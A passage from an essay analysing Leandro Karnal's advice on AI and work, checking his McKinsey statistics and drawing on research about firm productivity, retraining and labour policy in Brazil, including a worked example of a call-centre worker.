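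Other forecasters favour different abilities. Embrapa's *Tecnologia e talento humano em alta* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicts that the next millionaires may be electricians, plumbers and carpenters. In *Para CEO da Palantir, só técnicos e 'neurodivergentes' têm futuro*, Fore (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, sees a future only for skilled trade workers and neurodivergent people. They may all be sincere, but each forecaster predicts demand for something he has, needs or sells. Karp has dyslexia, Huang's customers need electricians to build data centres, and Tadros's organisation sells courses.

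Claims about particular graduates are easier to check, and they conflict. Leme's *Veja* column *Ajudar o povo de humanas* (2026) reports that AI is making graduates in history, social science and communication more competitive. The Senado Federal's *IA para o bem* slides (2025) describe the *pejotização* of communication and media graduates, in which firms hire them as one-person companies instead of employees, and they lose paid holidays, the extra month's salary at the end of the year and other protections. According to the slides, the gains go to highly specialised staff at large companies who have experience using AI. Both accounts could be true if communication graduates find work more easily but on worse terms.

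The strongest wage evidence comes from the United States and predates generative AI. David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, and that pay grew most in jobs that combined social with mathematical skills. These findings are much more encouraging for people with both skills than for those with only social skills, including a large group of domestic and care workers in Brazil, who use patience and empathy all day and are among the country's worst-paid workers. An ability that is hard to automate can still be poorly paid if many people have it and the families who need it can't afford to pay more.

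Karnal made nearly the same complaint about teaching, his own profession. When asked in 2015 why it doesn't attract the most gifted students, he blamed low prestige, comparatively low pay and, above all, a failure to understand what it means to have a good human being in a classroom.

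## His advice to workers and companies

Valuable abilities don't guarantee a good living (Karnal's complaint about teachers' pay is an example), so workers and firms still have to decide how to respond to AI. His only advice on this with a known date comes from the Chapecó talk, where he shared the stage with the heads of a protein-snack company, a time-clock app and a housing developer.

### What he told the audience in Chapecó

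According to ACIC, Karnal listed five steps to successful entrepreneurship: *protagonismo*, enough balance to think strategically, learning from mistakes, constant reinvention and looking beyond the usual. He said that the history of entrepreneurship is full of falls, and that success depends on being the protagonist "all the time". He advised anyone who makes a mistake to take steps not to repeat it. He added that he would continue to exist as a professional only if he kept learning.

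Karnal then warned about AI, "Quem não trabalhar com isso ficará para trás" (whoever doesn't work with this will fall behind). In support, he cited surveys of companies that had adopted AI, in which 63% of executives reported higher revenue and 44% said AI had reduced costs. He closed by saying that not changing is fatal. ACIC's account of the AI passage includes no advice on which tools to buy, what to use them for or what to tell staff.

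Karnal advised companies to adopt AI, set strategic goals and, in the part of the talk on leadership, give teams flexibility and support. He offered employees less, since the five steps are for entrepreneurs and only the remark about learning clearly applies to anyone with a job. An owner can decide whether to buy a chatbot and what to do with the hours it saves, but her receptionist has no say in either decision, even if she learns to use it well. A "fall" may also hurt the receptionist more, because she could lose her income while the owner could lose a year's software subscription.

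### The source of the 63% and 44%

Both figures appear in McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, published in November 2019, and the wording is so similar that a coincidence is very unlikely. If Karnal spoke in August 2023, the figures were almost four years old and McKinsey had published at least three newer editions.

The age of the figures matters because "AI" meant something else in 2019. McKinsey asked executives about 33 uses of AI in eight business functions. Those who reported higher revenue often credited systems for setting prices, predicting who would buy or forecasting demand, and many of the savings came from factories that used AI to improve yield or energy use. An audience in 2023 would naturally have taken the numbers as evidence about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not exist when McKinsey ran the survey.

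ACIC's version also omits that executives reported these gains "in the business units where their companies use AI", and instead describes rising revenue and falling company costs. A retailer would count among the 63% if better AI recommendations increased its online sales, even if the rest of the business were shrinking. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020), only 22% of respondents credited AI with more than 5% of their company's operating profit, while 48% put its share below 5%.

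In 2019, 58% of respondents said their organisations had built AI into at least one process or product. If the 63% covers only that group, about 37 in every 100 companies reported a revenue gain from AI.

Even for the adopters, the survey can't show that AI caused the improvement. Suppose a firm that supplies Chapecó's meat plants buys forecasting software in the same year it hires a better sales manager and its biggest customer expands, and sales rise by 8%. Its director may credit the software, particularly if she chose it, but nobody knows what sales would have been without it. Firms that adopt early also tend to be larger and better run, so they might have grown faster anyway. And a firm that tried AI, lost money and gave up may no longer count as an adopter.

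McKinsey's survey offers some support for Karnal's warning. A small group of "high performers" reported much larger gains than other adopters, and McKinsey thought the gap between heavy users and laggards might widen. But these companies had done more than adopt AI. They averaged 11 uses of it, compared with about three among other adopters, and 72% said their AI strategy matched their corporate strategy, compared with 29% of the rest. They had also retrained a larger share of their staff. The survey is therefore better evidence for planning and training than for buying AI just because competitors have it.

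### What firms have gained since

McKinsey (2025) found that 88% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, though large companies dominate such surveys. The figure was 58% in 2019, but the definition has since changed, so the two are roughly comparable at best. Only 39% of respondents in 2025 credited AI with any effect on company-wide profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%.

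Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2026 on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Like the 63%, these figures are self-reported, so any doubts about self-reporting apply equally to both.

In a 2026 study of more than 12,000 firms, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues tried to isolate AI's effect on productivity. Better firms may adopt AI first, so the researchers used adoption among similar American firms to predict adoption by European ones. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4% on average, without reducing employment in the short run. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and were bigger where firms also invested in software, data and training.

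The two 2026 studies conflict less than they appear to, because a manager could easily miss a 4% gain in a year when prices and demand were also changing. Both use data from before the latest AI systems, so returns may be higher now. On this evidence, Karnal's advice to adopt AI was reasonable for many companies, but the figures he used made the payoff look more common and better established than it was. His advice was weakest for the small businesses that a local association tends to attract.

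It may be true that "whoever doesn't work with this will fall behind", but those who do work with AI won't necessarily get ahead. If every accountant in Chapecó uses it to prepare tax returns in half the time, competition will probably push fees down, and much of the gain will go to clients. An accountant who refuses to use AI will lose business, but the others will have to work hard just to maintain their position.

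### Whether learning pays

"Keep learning" is good advice in that few people are worse off for knowing more. Whether a course is worth the money and time depends on the course, the student and the local demand for what it teaches.

The people who most need retraining often get the least of it. International surveys by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, consistently find that low-skilled adults train much less than highly skilled ones. Employers have a reason to limit training, as the economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s. A worker can take a general skill to a competitor, so the firm that paid for it may not get its money back. In the 2019 McKinsey survey, nearly six in ten respondents at companies using AI said that at least some of their workforce had retrained because of it in the past year, but this could include companies where only a few analysts had done so.

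Brazil partly solves Becker's problem with a compulsory payroll levy that funds the training networks Senai and Senac. The levy spreads the cost of courses among employers, but it doesn't replace the wages students lose while they study. People outside formal employment are in a worse position. Senado Federal slides from 2025 describe growing numbers of "data workers" and platform workers whose conditions are moving further from decent work, and people in such jobs usually have no employer who could pay for their training.

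The effect of training on earnings varies widely. David McKenzie's 2017 review of programmes in developing countries found that for every hundred people offered vocational training, only two or three more found work than would have done so anyway. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found much better results in American programmes that screened applicants, trained them for particular industries and helped them into jobs. In randomised trials, these programmes raised participants' earnings by roughly an eighth to a third. In Brazil, Stephen O'Connell and colleagues found in 2017 that public courses raised employment more when the government used firms' requests to decide what to teach and where.

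Even successful training may not make up for losing a job. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s later earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. In a later study of displaced workers in Washington State, they estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The studies cover different states and periods, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but a worker who lost 25% of their earnings and then gained 9 to 13% through training would still earn about 15 to 18% less than if they hadn't lost the job.

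The study closest to Karnal's advice is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues. They used records of 1.6 million spells in American public job programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Training paid off for workers from occupations exposed to AI, though about 25% less than for others. But those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Most of those years predate ChatGPT, and the trainees were mostly poor or recently out of work, so the result may not hold for a lawyer in 2026. Still, it suggests that advising workers to learn is different from advising them to learn AI.

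### A call-centre worker in Recife

Joana is a hypothetical 24-year-old who answers billing calls in Recife for the minimum wage, R$1,621 a month in 2026. Duque found that employment and pay were falling in her age group. Her call centre has 300 attendants who each handle 60 calls a day, for a total of 18,000.

The company first gives its attendants an AI assistant that suggests answers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a tool among 5,172 customer-support agents and found that it helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. If Joana's centre gets the same gain, each attendant handles 69 calls and 261 people can do the work of 300. The company then lets a chatbot handle 40% of calls on its own. The remaining 10,800 calls need 157 attendants.

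Joana can follow Karnal's advice by mastering the assistant and studying her mistakes. If she rises from 200th to 100th in the centre's performance ranking, she keeps her job, but someone else loses theirs because the company still needs only 157 people. Effort can change who keeps a job, but the number of jobs depends on the volume of calls, the software and management. If all 300 attendants followed the advice equally well, 143 would still lose their jobs, or more if their efforts made each attendant faster.

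Her experience may also be worth less than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains among novices, while the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. The Consultoria Legislativa da Câmara dos Deputados (2026), the lower house's staff of policy advisers, similarly concludes from the research literature that more skilled workers may be among those hit hardest, because AI lowers the skill that some tasks require. This could also reduce inequality within an occupation, but Joana, with five years of practice, would have much less reason to welcome that than a beginner would.

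The employer sees these changes as savings. In McKinsey's 2020 survey, more than half of the companies that reported automating contact centres said AI had cut their costs there. Some of the savings may come from shorter calls or fewer errors, but wages are a call centre's main expense. "44% reduced costs" is good news to an owner in the audience, but the cost being reduced may be Joana's salary.

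Suppose she decides to become a nursing technician. The course takes at least 1,200 hours, plus an internship. At 15 hours a week, the classes alone take at least 80 weeks. If she loses her job at the start, unemployment insurance gives her at most five monthly payments, and after that she needs savings, help from relatives or another job. If her rent is covered, whether she finishes will depend largely on her own discipline.

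Studying to become a nursing technician could roughly double her wage. In 2022 Congress set a pay floor of R$3,325 a month for the job, but the Supreme Court left much of its application in private hospitals to collective bargaining. How much she gains from studying therefore depends partly on legislators, judges and a union.

### The burden on individuals

Critics of this kind of advice object that it turns a shared problem into a test of character. If learning and *protagonismo* bring success, they argue, people who fail must have learned too little or taken too little charge. IHU (2021), in a summary of Michael Sandel's *The Tyranny of Merit*, describes how a society that promises people they can rise through their own efforts harshly judges those who don't. The summary is not about Karnal, but the criticism applies rather well to his advice to disregard luck, since Joana did not choose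 for software to become able to do her work.

ACIC's report of the talk contains nothing about unions, social insurance or regulation, though he may have considered them elsewhere. The PUCRS slides on inequality and the role of the state have no text beneath their headings, and no column or interview has turned up in which he develops either point in relation to AI. According to the course summary, the more individuals invest in education, the better they will adapt to a changing market, and people and companies should think of the collective. The layout doesn't make clear whether these points are Karnal's or those of his co-teacher, Trajano.

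It would be unfair to demand a programme of social reform from a short talk to business people, but the conditions in which people adapt can also change. Joana can enrol in a course this month, but she can't change labour law by being more proactive. She has time for evening classes only because a Brazilian labour regulation limits call-centre shifts to six hours. *O futuro das empresas não depende das urnas* (2026), Jornal de Brasília's preview of a business event, reports that the Senate has also voted 75 to 1 to end the "6x1" schedule of six working days for each day off.

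Such rules can have drawbacks. A shorter week at the same pay makes each hour of human work more expensive, which could lead a call centre to adopt a chatbot sooner. Labour law also gives little direct help to the more than one-third of Brazilian workers in informal jobs. And because contributions from wages fund much of Brazil's social insurance, a dismissal can reduce the system's income while adding to its claims. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Inteligência artificial, automação do trabalho, empregabilidade e previdência social* rightly treats employability and social insurance together.

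Sweden gives workers financial support to "keep learning." Since 2022, eligible mid-career workers have been able to study full-time for up to 44 weeks while receiving up to 80% of their pay, subject to a ceiling. The reform grew out of an agreement between unions and employers. Brazil may not be able to afford an equivalent. The Swedish scheme can't guarantee that a course will lead to a job, but it helps workers cover living costs while they study.

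Employers can do some of this without waiting for Congress. The business people in Chapecó could pay for courses during working hours, warn staff well before automating their work, or offer them other posts first. Karnal's advice to give teams flexibility and support is consistent with these measures, but it would have been more useful if he had applied it to the people whose jobs AI might replace.
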